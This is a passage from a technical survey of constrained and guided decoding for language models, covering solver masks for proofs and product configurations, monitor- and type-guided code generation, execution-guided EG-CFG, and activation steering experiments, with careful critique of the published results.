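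The proofs in the other experiment use a single rule, *resolution*, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A proof starts from a set of statements and applies the rule until it reaches the empty statement, written `()`, which shows that the original statements contradict each other.

Ma and Hu asked for proofs that $n+1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only $n$ holes. With two pigeons and one hole, let 1 mean "pigeon 1 is in the hole" and 2 mean "pigeon 2 is in the hole". The starting statements are `(1)`, `(2)` and `(-1 + -2)`, where the minus sign means "not" and the plus sign means "or". The third statement means that the two pigeons cannot both be in the hole.

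Only two new statements follow in one step, `(-1)` and `(-2)`. The mask therefore makes the model write an opening bracket, a minus sign, either 1 or 2, and then a closing bracket. If it writes `(-2)`, this contradicts `(2)`, so `()` becomes available and the model can finish. If it writes `(-1)`, the only new statement left is `()`.

With one hole, many of the models sometimes found a proof without the mask, and each succeeded in all 50 attempts with it. With two holes, no model succeeded without the mask, and every model succeeded every time with it. The mask may account for nearly all of this success. In the one-hole problem, a program that picked legal steps at random would also finish within three steps if it never repeated a statement, and Ma and Hu note that their software can forbid repetition.

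The same is true of larger pigeonhole problems, given enough time. There are only finitely many statements to derive, and resolution is guaranteed to reach `()` eventually if the starting statements are contradictory. The two-hole problem has six variables, which allows at most 729 statements that don't contain both a variable and its negation. A random chooser might not have finished within the experiment's 1,000-token limit, but Ma and Hu report no run with random choices, so we can't tell from the 100 percent result how much the models contributed.

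The two conditions also used different prompts. The example proof for the unmasked models included a line of explanation before each step, while the one for the masked models listed only the steps. One-hole attempts were limited to 100 tokens, so the explanations may have caused some unmasked models to run out of tokens.

With three holes, the list of legal steps grew too large for the software to handle. Ma and Hu then added a shortcut that makes the model close the bracket as soon as the statement is a legal conclusion, since a longer statement would only be weaker. With this shortcut, Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smaller models, could complete the proof. But the shortcut also forces the model to write `()` once it is available, so the model no longer has to detect that the proof is about to end.

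Generation was still slow on longer proofs. Qwen2.5 7B generated 24.7 tokens per second on its shortest three-hole proof, which took 126 statements, and 5.5 tokens per second on its longest, which took 627.

On the same problem with no solver, ChatGPT-5 wrote 74 valid steps, some of them useless or repetitive, and then incorrectly reported a contradiction on the 75th. A mask would have blocked that last step but allowed the useless ones.

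### Choices that must fit together

A proof can still be completed after a pointless step. In a laptop specification, though, each choice rules out others, so a series of legal choices can leave no way to complete it.

Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, address this by having a solver work out the consequences of every choice before the model makes the next one. Someone supplies a formula $\mathcal{F}$ that states all the rules. After the model has assigned values $v_1, \dots, v_k$ to the variables $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the solver keeps the *residual formula*

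$$\mathcal{F}_k = \mathcal{F} \wedge (x_1 = v_1) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_k = v_k)$$

which states the rules together with the choices so far. For the next variable, the solver finds every value that appears in at least one complete solution of $\mathcal{F}_k$. The model may choose only from those values. If just one is left, the system writes it without calling the model.

The paper illustrates this with a laptop, and three of its parts are enough to show the method. The processor can be an i5, i7 or i9, the memory 8, 16 or 32 GB, and the battery standard or extended. An i7 or i9 needs at least 16 GB of memory, and 16 GB or more needs an extended battery. Of the 18 possible combinations, 8 satisfy both rules.

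| Part | Values the solver permits | Value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i7 | Model |
| Memory | 16 GB, 32 GB | 16 GB | Model |
| Battery | Extended | Extended | Solver |

The benefit is clearer if the model has to choose the battery right after the processor. Neither rule involves both parts, so a checker that waited until it could apply a rule directly would let the model combine an i7 with a standard battery, and then no amount of memory would be acceptable. The solver rules out the standard battery because every complete solution with an i7 has an extended one.

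Any result the system returns satisfies the formula, but it can fail to answer if the solver takes too long. Unlike LogicGuide, the system doesn't require the model to formalise anything, so any mistranslation would come from whoever wrote the rules.

Previti and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 89 problems, including product configuration, scheduling and routing, some with thousands of variables. They compared it with a propose-and-check system, which rejects and resamples any value that rules out a complete solution. Computing the permitted values in advance was faster on most problems and needed far fewer calls to the model. With a 20-minute limit per problem, the method ran out of time on one problem, while the propose-and-check system ran out of time on three and failed to produce usable values on four others.

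The solver took little time compared with the model, accounting for a median of 1.1 percent of the running time, and for less than 10 percent on about nine in ten of the problems that both systems solved. These figures probably understate the solver's usual share somewhat, because the researchers selected problems on which it could do its repeated work within their budget.

In the median problem, the solver had left only one possible value for 51 percent of the variables, so the model had no choice to make for about half the output. The pigeonhole experiment has no comparison with random choices, but the researchers ran one on the propose-and-check system. Random values were enough for problems with a few options per variable but failed on every arithmetic problem from a standard solver benchmark, where the ranges are large or unlimited. The model therefore contributed something on the arithmetic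 problems, if only by proposing more plausible numbers.

### When the only legal value is unwelcome

A laptop that satisfies the solver's rules may not be the one the customer asked for. For example, if the prompt requests a standard battery but the model starts by choosing an i7, the solver then permits only an extended battery, and the system delivers a laptop with one.

Previti and colleagues therefore added a version that can undo earlier choices. Before each choice, it asks the model whether any permitted value suits the request. If the answer is no, it bans those values and backtracks until a solution is possible again. In this case, it bans the extended battery, undoes the choices of memory and the i7, and arrives at an i5 with 8 GB and a standard battery.

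The researchers compared the two versions on 98 combinations of problem and prompt. gpt-oss-120b judged that 92 of the original version's results conflicted with the prompt, compared with 13 for the version that could go back. GPT-5.5, which had not generated any of the results, counted 90 and 14. They had kept only prompts that caused a conflict in both versions, so the 92 does not measure how often conflicts arise with ordinary requests.

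When given 35 requests that no valid solution could meet, the new version correctly reported 33 as impossible. For the other two, the model did not detect that the permitted values conflicted with the request.

The bans can rule out acceptable solutions because they apply everywhere, not just to the combination that caused the problem. For example, a customer might want 16 GB of memory and accept an extended battery only with an i9. If the model starts with an i7, the system bans the extended battery, and the only valid laptop left has 8 GB. The model rejects that too, so the system reports that nothing fits, although an i9 with 16 GB and an extended battery would have met the customer's requirements. Previti and colleagues chose broad bans because banning one combination at a time could take exponentially many attempts, each with further calls to the model.

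## Program code checked for names and types while it is written

Someone had to write the rules for the laptop before a solver could enforce them, but programming languages already have many of their rules written. A compiler enforces these rules when it turns source code into a form a computer can run. For example, code may use only names that exist, and each value must have a suitable *type*. The type is the kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and determines what the code can do with it.

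An ordinary compiler checks finished programs, so checking code while a model writes it requires a different tool. Early tools of this kind checked database queries written in SQL. One of them, PICARD (2021), worked with a model that developed several candidate queries in parallel. According to *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022), PICARD tested the most probable next tokens for each candidate and rejected those that broke SQL's grammar or named a table missing from the database. *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023) reports that this removed almost all invalid queries.

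Gabriel Poesia and others built Synchromesh in 2022, before LogicGuide. Synchromesh also covered small languages for charts and calendars. It had to recheck the whole program after every token, as Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) point out in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*.

### How a monitor finds the permitted names

A software project may define its names across hundreds of files, and a model usually sees only a small part of them. When a human programmer types a dot after an object, a code editor helps with this problem by listing the object's *members*, the data and operations (called methods) that belong to it. *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same lists to mask a model's options for its next token, a method called *monitor-guided decoding*.

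The monitor is a state tracker that spends most of its time waiting. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes freely until the text ends with an object and a dot.
2. The monitor then calls a *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. The analysis reads the unfinished file together with the project's other files and libraries, works out the object's type and returns the names of its members.
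3. These names become the monitor's state. The mask permits a token if it begins one of the names, or if it completes a name and continues with a symbol that can end one, such as an opening bracket.
4. After each token, the monitor discards the names that do not begin with that token and removes the token from the front of the others. Once the name has ended, the monitor goes back to waiting.

If $s$ is the set of strings in the state and $t$ is a token inside a name, the updated state is

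$$s' = \{u : tu \in s\}$$

where $tu$ means $t$ followed by $u$.

In one published example, SantaCoder, a small code model, had to complete a method that creates a server record from an address and a port number. The code so far ended with `ServerNode.Builder.newServerNode().`, and another file defined what could come next. SantaCoder continued with the names `host` and `port`, neither of which exists, so the code did not compile. The table shows what the same model does with the monitor.

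| Text after `newServerNode()` | Monitor's state | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| `.` | `withIp`, `withPort`, `newServerNode` and other members | `with` |
| `.with` | `Ip`, `Port` and any other remaining endings | `Ip` |
| `.withIp` | The empty string, because the name is complete | `(` |
| `.withIp(` | Waiting | Any token |

The mask ruled out `host` at the first step. SantaCoder still chose `withIp` from the permitted names using its own probabilities, and its finished code matched the original programmer's.

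### Small models with a monitor, and a large one without

For their main test, Agrawal and colleagues collected 100 open-source Java projects that appeared after the models' training data ended. They took 1,420 methods from these projects and cut them off just after a dot, at a total of 10,538 places. The models, which have all long been superseded, completed each truncated method six times. A case counts as compiling if at least one of the six attempts compiled inside the full project, and the last column also uses the best of the six.

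| Model and number of parameters | Compiled, without and with the monitor | Next name matched the original | Share of the original's names reproduced in order before the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | 52.4% and 65.4% | 76.9% and 83.8% | 31.9% and 34.3% |
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 60.0% and 73.0% | 82.4% and 88.4% | 38.1% and 40.7% |
| text-davinci-003, 175 billion | 62.7% and 74.3% | 86.2% and 91.2% | 45.0% and 47.3% |

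With the monitor, even the smallest model wrote code that compiled more often than text-davinci-003's did without it. But text-davinci-003's unassisted code was still closer to the original over the whole method, and when both models had the monitor, text-davinci-003 did better on every measure, including compilation.

The monitor also supplied information that the models lacked on their own. Nobody can reliably guess the name of a method in a file they have not seen, so an invented name does not necessarily mean that a model reasons badly about code. When the researchers gave SantaCoder the files that define the relevant types, along with the code after the gap, its compilation rate rose from 60.0 to 71.0 percent without the monitor. Adding the monitor raised the rate to 80.3 percent, so it still helped when the model had more context. In a timing test with a 6-billion-parameter model, generation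 took 83 percent longer on average with the monitor.

Code written with the monitor can still fail to compile because compilers check more than whether a name is permitted. In a variation on the server example, a single method, `withIpPort`, takes both the address and the port. With the monitor on, SantaCoder used the right name but passed only the address, then called the method again with the port. With a second monitor that counted arguments, it completed the call correctly.

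That example comes from a set of ten that the researchers wrote to test other rules, some of which depend on the order of events, like the rules for moving blocks. In one case, the model tried to stop a music player that had already stopped, so the monitor made it write `reset()`, the only legal call. In another, the model had to write code that deposits money at a cash machine. Without the monitor, its code waited for a reply before sending an amount. With the monitor, it wrote `send(0).recv()`, which follows the machine's protocol but deposits nothing.

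### Tokens that cross the end of a name

A programming language divides text into names and symbols, while a model divides it into tokens, and the boundaries often don't match. A long name can take several tokens, so the monitor has to track partial names. In the Java test, about 37 percent of the methods contained a name that took at least four tokens on average. All the models were much worse at predicting such names, and the monitor helped most with them.

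A token can also run past the end of a name. In the code that Li and colleagues generate, `({` is a single token, but the round bracket belongs to a function call and the curly one begins the function's argument. The monitor's mask checks such a token only as far as the first symbol after the name. For example, after `withIp` it would permit the token `()))` even if there were no earlier brackets for the last two to close. Li and colleagues identify this as a flaw in the method. The condition that triggers the monitor has a similar gap. If a model's vocabulary had `.host` as a single token, the text would never end in a dot, and the monitor would miss the invented name.

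One solution, used in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), is to feed each proposed token to the checker one character at a time and accept it only if the whole token passes. The same checker then works wherever tokens begin or end, and with any model's vocabulary.

Li and colleagues use a method called *token healing*. Their parser supplies a pattern for the next piece of code. If the last token runs past the end of that pattern, the system removes the token but keeps the characters that matched. The model then generates a new token, which must start with those characters and continue in a way that the next pattern allows. In the example, the system keeps the round bracket, and the model can choose `({` again because a curly bracket is legal there.

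### Whether an expression can still be put right

Mündler and colleagues check all the code the model writes, not only the names after a dot. Their checker covers a large part of the programming language TypeScript. It is an automaton, a program that changes state with each character it reads. Its state records the current position in the grammar, the names defined so far with their types, and the type of value the current function must return.

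An unfinished expression with the wrong type may still become one with the right type. In one example, `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs text, but a checker should not reject `num` yet, because the model could still write `num.toString()`, which turns the number into text. Without a checker, CodeLlama 34B instead wrote `, 10)`, which ended the argument while it was still a number, and the program did not compile.

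The checker determines what to permit by searching a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations. From "number", the member `toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". Because this path exists, the checker permits `.toString` but not `, 10)`. CodeLlama then wrote the correct call.

By design, every state of the automaton can lead to a program with correct types. The type rules therefore can't leave the model at a dead end, and any program it finishes will satisfy them. However, the checker can reject correct code because it ignores some complicated types to make sure that the search always stops. It also requires type labels in a few places where TypeScript makes them optional.

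Testing the whole vocabulary at every step exceeded a five-minute limit on every task, so the system draws one token and tests it. If the token fails, the system sets its probability to zero and draws again, which gives the same final probabilities as excluding every invalid token before drawing. The first draw passed 99.4 percent of the time with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and 99.9 percent of the time with Gemma 2 27B. The rare failures still matter because a single bad token is enough to stop a program from compiling.

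### Scripts that cannot crash, and graphs of unfinished work

Code that compiles can still crash when it runs. Li and colleagues wanted to prevent such crashes in a computer game that generates new spells and abilities at the player's request, since no programmer sees the code before the game runs it. The language model writes this code in sLua, their restricted version of the scripting language Lua.

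The tracker keeps a tree of small parsers, each of which handles one kind of construction, such as a text expression or a function call. It also records which names are available at that point in the code and their types, and uses this record to fill in each parser's grammar. If the unfinished code could continue in several ways, the tree has a branch for each, and the tracker removes the branches that the next piece of code contradicts.

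Li and colleagues prove that every script the system completes for the game will stop and run without errors. The proof relies on both the parser and the design of the language, sLua. sLua has no lists that code could read past the end of, a function cannot call itself, and a "while" loop ends after 100 rounds. To hurt an enemy on a certain square, a script must use a function that does nothing if the square is empty.

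The guarantee does not cover whether the model ever finishes writing the script. The prompt stated that sLua does not allow comments, but Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, the model in these experiments, sometimes started one anyway. In one case it left out the semicolon at the end of a line and then wrote a slash to start a comment, which many languages open with two slashes. The parser accepted the first slash as a division sign and rejected the second, and the model then produced arithmetic without end. A number and a semicolon would have completed the line, so this wasn't strictly a dead end, but the model never wrote them.

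*Projectional Decoding* (Chen, Hernández López and Babikian, 2026) describes a system that keeps a graph of the unfinished program. The system marks each part of the graph as certain if the model has already written it, possible if the model may still write it, absent if the rules exclude it, or an error. It tries each grammatical next token on the graph and masks those that produce an error.

In one illustration, the model is writing a line that adds something to `total`, under a rule that `total` must never be negative. The system blocks `x`, because `x` might be negative, but permits `max`, which could begin an expression that replaces negative values with zero. It also permits `0`, although adding zero leaves the total unchanged.

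This system guarantees less than the automaton. It blocks the errors it can detect at each step, but the model can still reach a dead end. The system cannot go back, so generation then stops and leaves an invalid program. In tests with three sizes of the Qwen3 model, between 73 and 80 percent of programs satisfied all the rules.

### Does code that compiles also work?

Agrawal and colleagues compared generated code with the original but did not report whether it worked. Mündler and colleagues measured compilation and correctness on two standard sets of short programming tasks, with tests for each task. Six models wrote 6,120 programs in all. The checker reduced the number that did not compile by 61 percent, from 540 to 211, but raised the share that passed their tests only from 58.4 to 60.3 percent.

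The gain was small mainly because 91 percent of the programs compiled without the checker. The checker could have raised the pass rate by at most 8.8 points, even if every program it repaired had worked. Looking only at the programs that compiled because of the checker is more informative. Mündler and colleagues give these counts for two of the models, and the counts for the others follow from their published percentages.

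| Model | Programs that compiled only with the checker | How many of these passed the tests | Pass rate of programs that compiled without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99 | 15 (15%) | 40% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 97 | 28 (29%) | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 19 (37%) | 65% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 34 | 21 (62%) | 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26 | 17 (65%) | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21 | 15 (71%) | 81% |

About a third of the rescued programs passed the tests. The proportion was much higher for the better models, which had probably made small mistakes in otherwise sound solutions. DeepSeek Coder, for example, wrote a correct loop to find a number's largest divisor but did not specify what to return if the loop found nothing. The checker made it add another statement, and it wrote `return 1`. The weaker models needed the checker most, but more than half of their rescued programs still failed.

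Mündler and colleagues emphasise that correctness improved for every model, but they kept every program that compiled without help and used the checker only to regenerate the others. Programs that don't compile always fail their tests, so regenerating them could not lower the score and was very likely to raise it. They also didn't test a second attempt without the checker, so some of the gain might come from the extra try.

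The researchers also asked each model to repair all 540 broken programs and included the compiler's error message in the prompt. Here the checker raised the average pass rate from about 32 to 39 percent. The gain was larger because every program started out broken, but again only about 36 percent of the additional programs that compiled were correct.

The guarantee covers only finished programs, so it is consistent with the 211 programs that still failed to compile. Many of these ran out of time or tokens in the same way as the game script with the stray slash. In one, the checker blocked CodeLlama from using `.sort` on a number, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding one legal operation after another.

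The results for Projectional Decoding also show that a program can follow the rules and still give the wrong answer. The task was to turn a question about a scene of simple objects into a short program that finds the answer.

| Model | Help | Programs that obeyed all the rules | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Grammar only | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Grammar and graph | 73.7% | 36.0% |
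| Qwen3 8B | None | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Grammar only | 61.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Grammar and graph | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 55.4% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | Grammar only | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | Grammar and graph | 73.3% | 37.3% |

With the largest model, the full method raised the share of valid programs by about 18 percentage points but did not raise the share of correct answers. The smallest model improved greatly, but only 9 percent of its unaided programs were grammatical. Its unaided score of 2.3 percent mostly reflected trouble with an unfamiliar notation, and enforcing the grammar alone raised it to 28 percent.

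Enforcing grammar helps less in languages that models know well. In the TypeScript study, only about 6 percent of compilation errors were syntax errors. Even so, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing SQL's grammar improved database query results for every model tested on a set of 1,034 questions.

The game scripts had no functional tests, so Li and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score their quality and counted failed attempts as zero. Their system had the highest success rate in 80 attempts. But of the scripts that scored 90 or more, 38 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself without the constraint, and 33 came from Qwen with it. Both models had a chance to correct their errors. Claude may have favoured its own work, so its lead of five is weak evidence that it wrote better scripts. Still, a model without the constraint could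 match the constrained one in the number of high-scoring scripts while failing more often overall.

A type checker cannot detect that a deposit of zero is useless or that a function returns the wrong number. Finding such mistakes usually requires running the code, which some systems do before the program is fully written.

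## Steering a model with the tracked state

*Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (Lavon, Katz and Wolf, 2025) describes EG-CFG, a system that runs unfinished code. It tracks state with the ordinary Python interpreter, which starts from a test case's input and updates the state as it runs each line. Unlike a type checker, EG-CFG never forbids a token. It uses guidance, giving the model a record of what the code did when it ran as extra information.

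### Running a program before it is finished

Each task comes with a description, the name of the function to write and a few test cases. In one published example, the function must find the first character that appears only once in a string, and one test expects `c` for the string `ababc`. Suppose the model has already written the loop that counts how often each character appears. Before the next line, EG-CFG does the following:

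1. It has the model write three possible continuations, each between two and eight lines long, depending on the settings.
2. It makes each continuation executable. If the code is not valid Python, the system adds `pass`, a statement that does nothing, to the last line. This is enough to complete a loop that has no body yet. If the code is still invalid, the system removes lines from the end until the rest is valid. It then discards duplicates.
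3. It runs each version on every test case and records a *trace*, which lists the lines executed, the values and types of the variables, the function calls, the results and any errors.
4. It puts the versions and their traces into the prompt, with a note that they are possible continuations and may be incomplete.

The model then writes the real next line. The traces stay the same until that line ends, and the system then produces new ones.

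In the example, one continuation returns the first character with a count of 1, and another returns the first with a count of 2. On `ababc`, they would return `c` and `a` respectively. EG-CFG does not mark either result as correct, but the prompt also contains the tests with their expected answers, which the model can compare with the results. The traces therefore show both the current state and where the next few lines might lead.

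Some runs prompt the model to write code in as many lines as possible, for instance by storing `x + y` in a variable before adding it to a list. This gives the interpreter more points at which it can run the program.

*Execution-Guided Within-Prompt Search for Programming-by-Example* (Verbruggen, 2025) writes the results of executing each line into the prompt and finds that the model uses them to guide its search, sometimes in effect going back to earlier attempts. An unfinished C program won't run because C programs must be compiled first, so *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Song and Tian, 2021) trains a neural network to approximate what the unfinished program would do.

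### How the traces change the next token

EG-CFG computes two predictions for each token, one from the prompt without the traces and one from the prompt with them. Let $h$ be the prompt and partial program without the traces, $h^+$ the same text with them, and $\pi$ the model's probability, as before. The score of a token $z$ is

$$\log \pi(z \mid h) + \gamma\,\big[\log \pi(z \mid h^+) - \log \pi(z \mid h)\big]$$

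where $\gamma$ is the strength of the guidance. If $\gamma$ is 0, the traces have no effect. If it is 1, the score is simply the model's prediction with the traces. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the traces make.

Suppose the model has written `if char_count[char] ==` and the next token is either `1`, which is correct, or `2`. Assume the model gives `1` a probability of 0.40 without the traces and 0.70 with them. With $\gamma = 3$, we cube each token's probability with the traces, divide by the square of its probability without them, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, `1` gets $0.7^3 / 0.4^2 \approx 2.14$ and `2` gets $0.3^3 / 0.6^2 = 0.075$, so the final probability of `1` is about 97 percent.

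| Guidance strength $\gamma$ | Probability of `1` | Probability of `2` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

EG-CFG writes the token with the highest score. In this example, it would write `2` without guidance and `1` at any of the other three strengths.

Strong guidance can also make the model choose a token that is unlikely with or without the traces. Suppose a third token had a probability of 0.001 without the traces and 0.02 with them, a twentyfold increase. With $\gamma = 3$, its score is $0.02^3 / 0.001^2 = 8$, much higher than the other tokens' scores.

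Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted the formula from image generation to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Their extra information was the user's prompt, which stays the same throughout. In their experiments, mild guidance improved written reasoning on arithmetic problems, while strong guidance lowered accuracy even though the answers remained well formed. Guidance also nearly doubled the computation because of the second prediction.

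Guidance cannot guarantee a working program, so EG-CFG runs each finished program on the tests. It returns the first program that passes all of them, and tries again with other settings after each failure. The experiments used six sampling temperatures (which control how varied the continuations are), four continuation lengths, two prompts and four guidance strengths, so each task could get up to 192 attempts. At guidance strength $\gamma = 0$ the traces have no influence, so the 48 attempts at that strength should produce only two different programs, one for each prompt.

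### The tests that guide the code also grade it

Lavon and colleagues used several standard collections of programming tasks. MBPP has 500 short Python tasks, HumanEval has 164, and CodeContests contains problems from programming competitions. The versions marked "ET" have the same tasks with more and harder tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a large open model from early 2025. MapCoder is an earlier method in which several copies of a model write and revise the code.

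| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt | MapCoder | EG-CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 82.8% | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| MBPP-ET | 64.8% | 69.6% | 73.0% |
| HumanEval | 82.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| HumanEval-ET | 79.2% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| CodeContests | 41.8% | 50.3% | 58.2% |

As Lavon and colleagues describe the method, the same MBPP tests appear in the prompt, produce the traces, and determine both when the system stops and its final score. The 96.6 percent is therefore the share of tasks for which the system found a program that passed tests it had been checking against throughout. It does not measure how often the program is right on inputs that the tests leave out. Using the tests this way can still be reasonable in practice, since programmers also run their tests while they write.

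The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task in one of every 50 independent attempts, on average, has a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once in 192. The effect would be smaller for EG-CFG because its attempts resemble each other, but the paper has no run that makes as many attempts without traces. The ordinary prompt also included the tests, but the model did not get repeated attempts checked against them. MapCoder is a fairer comparison because it also revises its work, and it matched EG-CFG on HumanEval.

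Chen, Song and Tian handled this differently in their 2021 tests on Karel, a small language for moving a robot around a grid. They gave their system five input-output examples, and its program had to give the right output on those five and on a sixth they withheld.

The ET benchmarks come closest to such a check. EG-CFG solved 69 more tasks than the ordinary prompt on MBPP, but only 41 more on MBPP-ET. With the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the gain fell from 169 tasks to 86. Many of the extra programs therefore seem to have passed only the easier tests. Even the smaller gains could be too high, because Lavon and colleagues do not say whether the original or the extended tests guided the ET runs.

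They also switched off parts of the method one at a time, using the small model.

| Version | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.2% | 59.8% |
| Traces with only the variables' final values and types | 76.4% | 51.2% |
| Guidance strength fixed at 1 | 75.2% | 48.2% |
| One continuation instead of several | 58.2% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary prompt | 49.4% | 42.6% |

The second row is the best evidence that the tracked state itself helps. That version apparently had as many attempts as the full method but less information about each run, and it solved 34 fewer tasks on MBPP and 43 fewer on MBPP-ET. Evidently, it helped to show the model how the values changed as well as their final values. The third row is harder to interpret because fixing the guidance strength also cuts the number of possible attempts from 192 to 48, which may account for some of the loss. With a single continuation,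 the gain on the harder tests almost disappeared.

EG-CFG depends on good tests. Lavon and colleagues concluded that in nine of the 17 MBPP tasks the large model failed, the generated code was right and the tests were faulty. A faulty test can also push the model towards wrong code. One test in the paper's illustration expects `c` as the first character that appears only once in `aabc`, but the correct answer is `b`.

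EG-CFG took an average of 123 seconds per MBPP task with the small model and 271 seconds with the large one, about the same as MapCoder. These times assume that all attempts at a task run in parallel, so they measure a user's wait rather than the total computation. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the researchers chose their hosting company partly because it supplied these probabilities.

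### Changing the state or forcing the answer

EG-CFG gives the model the state as text. In principle, a system could instead use activation steering to write the state directly into the network. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and steering adds another list to it, number by number.

If the output then changes as intended, the edit may have changed the value that the model computes from, or it may only have pushed the model towards a certain answer. For example, suppose the text says that a counter is at 3, and an edit is meant to change the model's internal value to 7. If the edit changed that value, the model should answer 14 when the next instruction is "double it" and 8 when it is "add one". If the edit only pushed the model towards 14, the model would answer 14 to both.

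*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes an experiment based on this idea. The task has eight states, each made up of a hidden bit and a visible part with four possible values. The visible part depends only on which moves occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. For example, moves Q and T lead to the same visible part in either order but to opposite hidden bits. The experiment used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, named after mathematical groups.

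They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder, to write down the state after every move. For the test, they supplied a correct record up to some point and then edited the activation at the token that shows the current hidden bit. Let $x$ be that activation, $s$ the current state, $s'$ the same state with the opposite hidden bit and $\mu(s)$ the average activation in state $s$. The edited activation is

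$$x' = x + P\big(\mu(s') - \mu(s)\big)$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in 16 directions associated with the hidden bit, out of 3,584 dimensions. The printed text stayed the same. A model that relied on the text would continue from $s$, and a model that relied on the edited value would continue from $s'$.

| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| The next bit followed the edited state | 80% | 91% |
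| The next bit followed the edited state after an equally complex edit in random directions | about 2% | about 2% |
| Lead of the answer for the actual next move over the answer for a different move | 57 points | 68 points |
| With a copied activation, the next bit followed the current move | 80% | 90% |

The third row corresponds to changing "double it" to "add one". The researchers kept the edited state and swapped the upcoming move for one that should lead to the other bit. The model's answer usually changed with the move, so the edit had not determined the answer in advance.

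The last row rules out the possibility that the model just copies a coming answer contained in the activation along with the state. The researchers took an activation from another run that was really in state $s'$ but went on to the opposite bit. The model followed that run's continuation in only 20 percent of cases with Q8 and 10 percent with D8. In the rest, it applied the move in its own prompt to the imported state.

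Training on written states was necessary, since the same edit did no better than chance in the original model and in a version trained only on final answers. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a value from activations, could still read the current bit perfectly in all three models, but this was easy because the bit was printed at that token. When the researchers repeated the main tests on a second model, Mistral 7B, the next bit followed the edited state in 93 to 94 percent of cases.

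The results were less clear when the Qwen model wrote its own record of the states. The researchers kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, which were 46 percent of runs for Q8 and 77 percent for D8. In these runs, the next bit followed the edit in 66 percent of cases for Q8, below the researchers' pass mark of 70 percent, and in 90 percent for D8. The final answer still followed the edited state in 72 percent of cases for Q8 and 85 percent for D8.

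These edits replaced a correct state with a wrong one to see how the model would respond, so they were not corrections. A brief search found no published system that recomputes activation steering from a state obtained by replaying the text. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) recalculates its steering direction several times for each token, but from the model's current activation rather than a tracked state.

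The method of Shih and colleagues would be hard to use in such a system for larger worlds. They could average activations for each of eight states, but a world of ten blocks has far too many states for that, so a tracker would have to edit individual facts, such as "A is on B". An extraction error would also be hard to notice, because the text would still show the old value while the model computed from a different one.

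### Steering that works in a different way

Shih and colleagues then tested a common form of steering, *function vectors*. To make one, researchers show a model many prompts with examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and average the outputs of the parts of the network that contribute most to the task. They then add this average to the model's activation on another prompt.

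On the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for direct edits. At most about 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that carried the hidden bit, so it mostly changed the activation in a different way, despite having a similar effect on the output. Later layers may still have turned this change into the same state.

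The researchers also studied two language tasks, turning verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating into Spanish with a Llama model. They started with prompts whose example answers were shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Each had a matching prompt with correct examples, from which they could copy activations. If a function vector recreates the state that a model naturally reaches during the task, copying the activation from the matching prompt at the same layer should also work.

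| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation at the tested layer and all later ones | 100% (reference) | 100% (reference) |
| Copy the natural activation at the tested layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector, scaled down to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The percentages measure how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer, compared with the first row. Function vectors worked only when they were far larger than the natural change, 77 times its size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same size scored 61 to 67 percent, slightly better than the task's own function vector. In Llama, only the task's own vector had an effect.

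In another test, the researchers relabeled the answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. This resembles the edit that produces 14 regardless of the next instruction.

The language tasks have no known update rule, though, so Shih and colleagues could not run the move-swapping test on them. They also used one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. A model might use a natural state that is spread over several tokens or layers, and copying a single activation would then fail. The experiments show that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at that point in the network, but they don't show what the large vectors do instead.

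### When the model already had the right value

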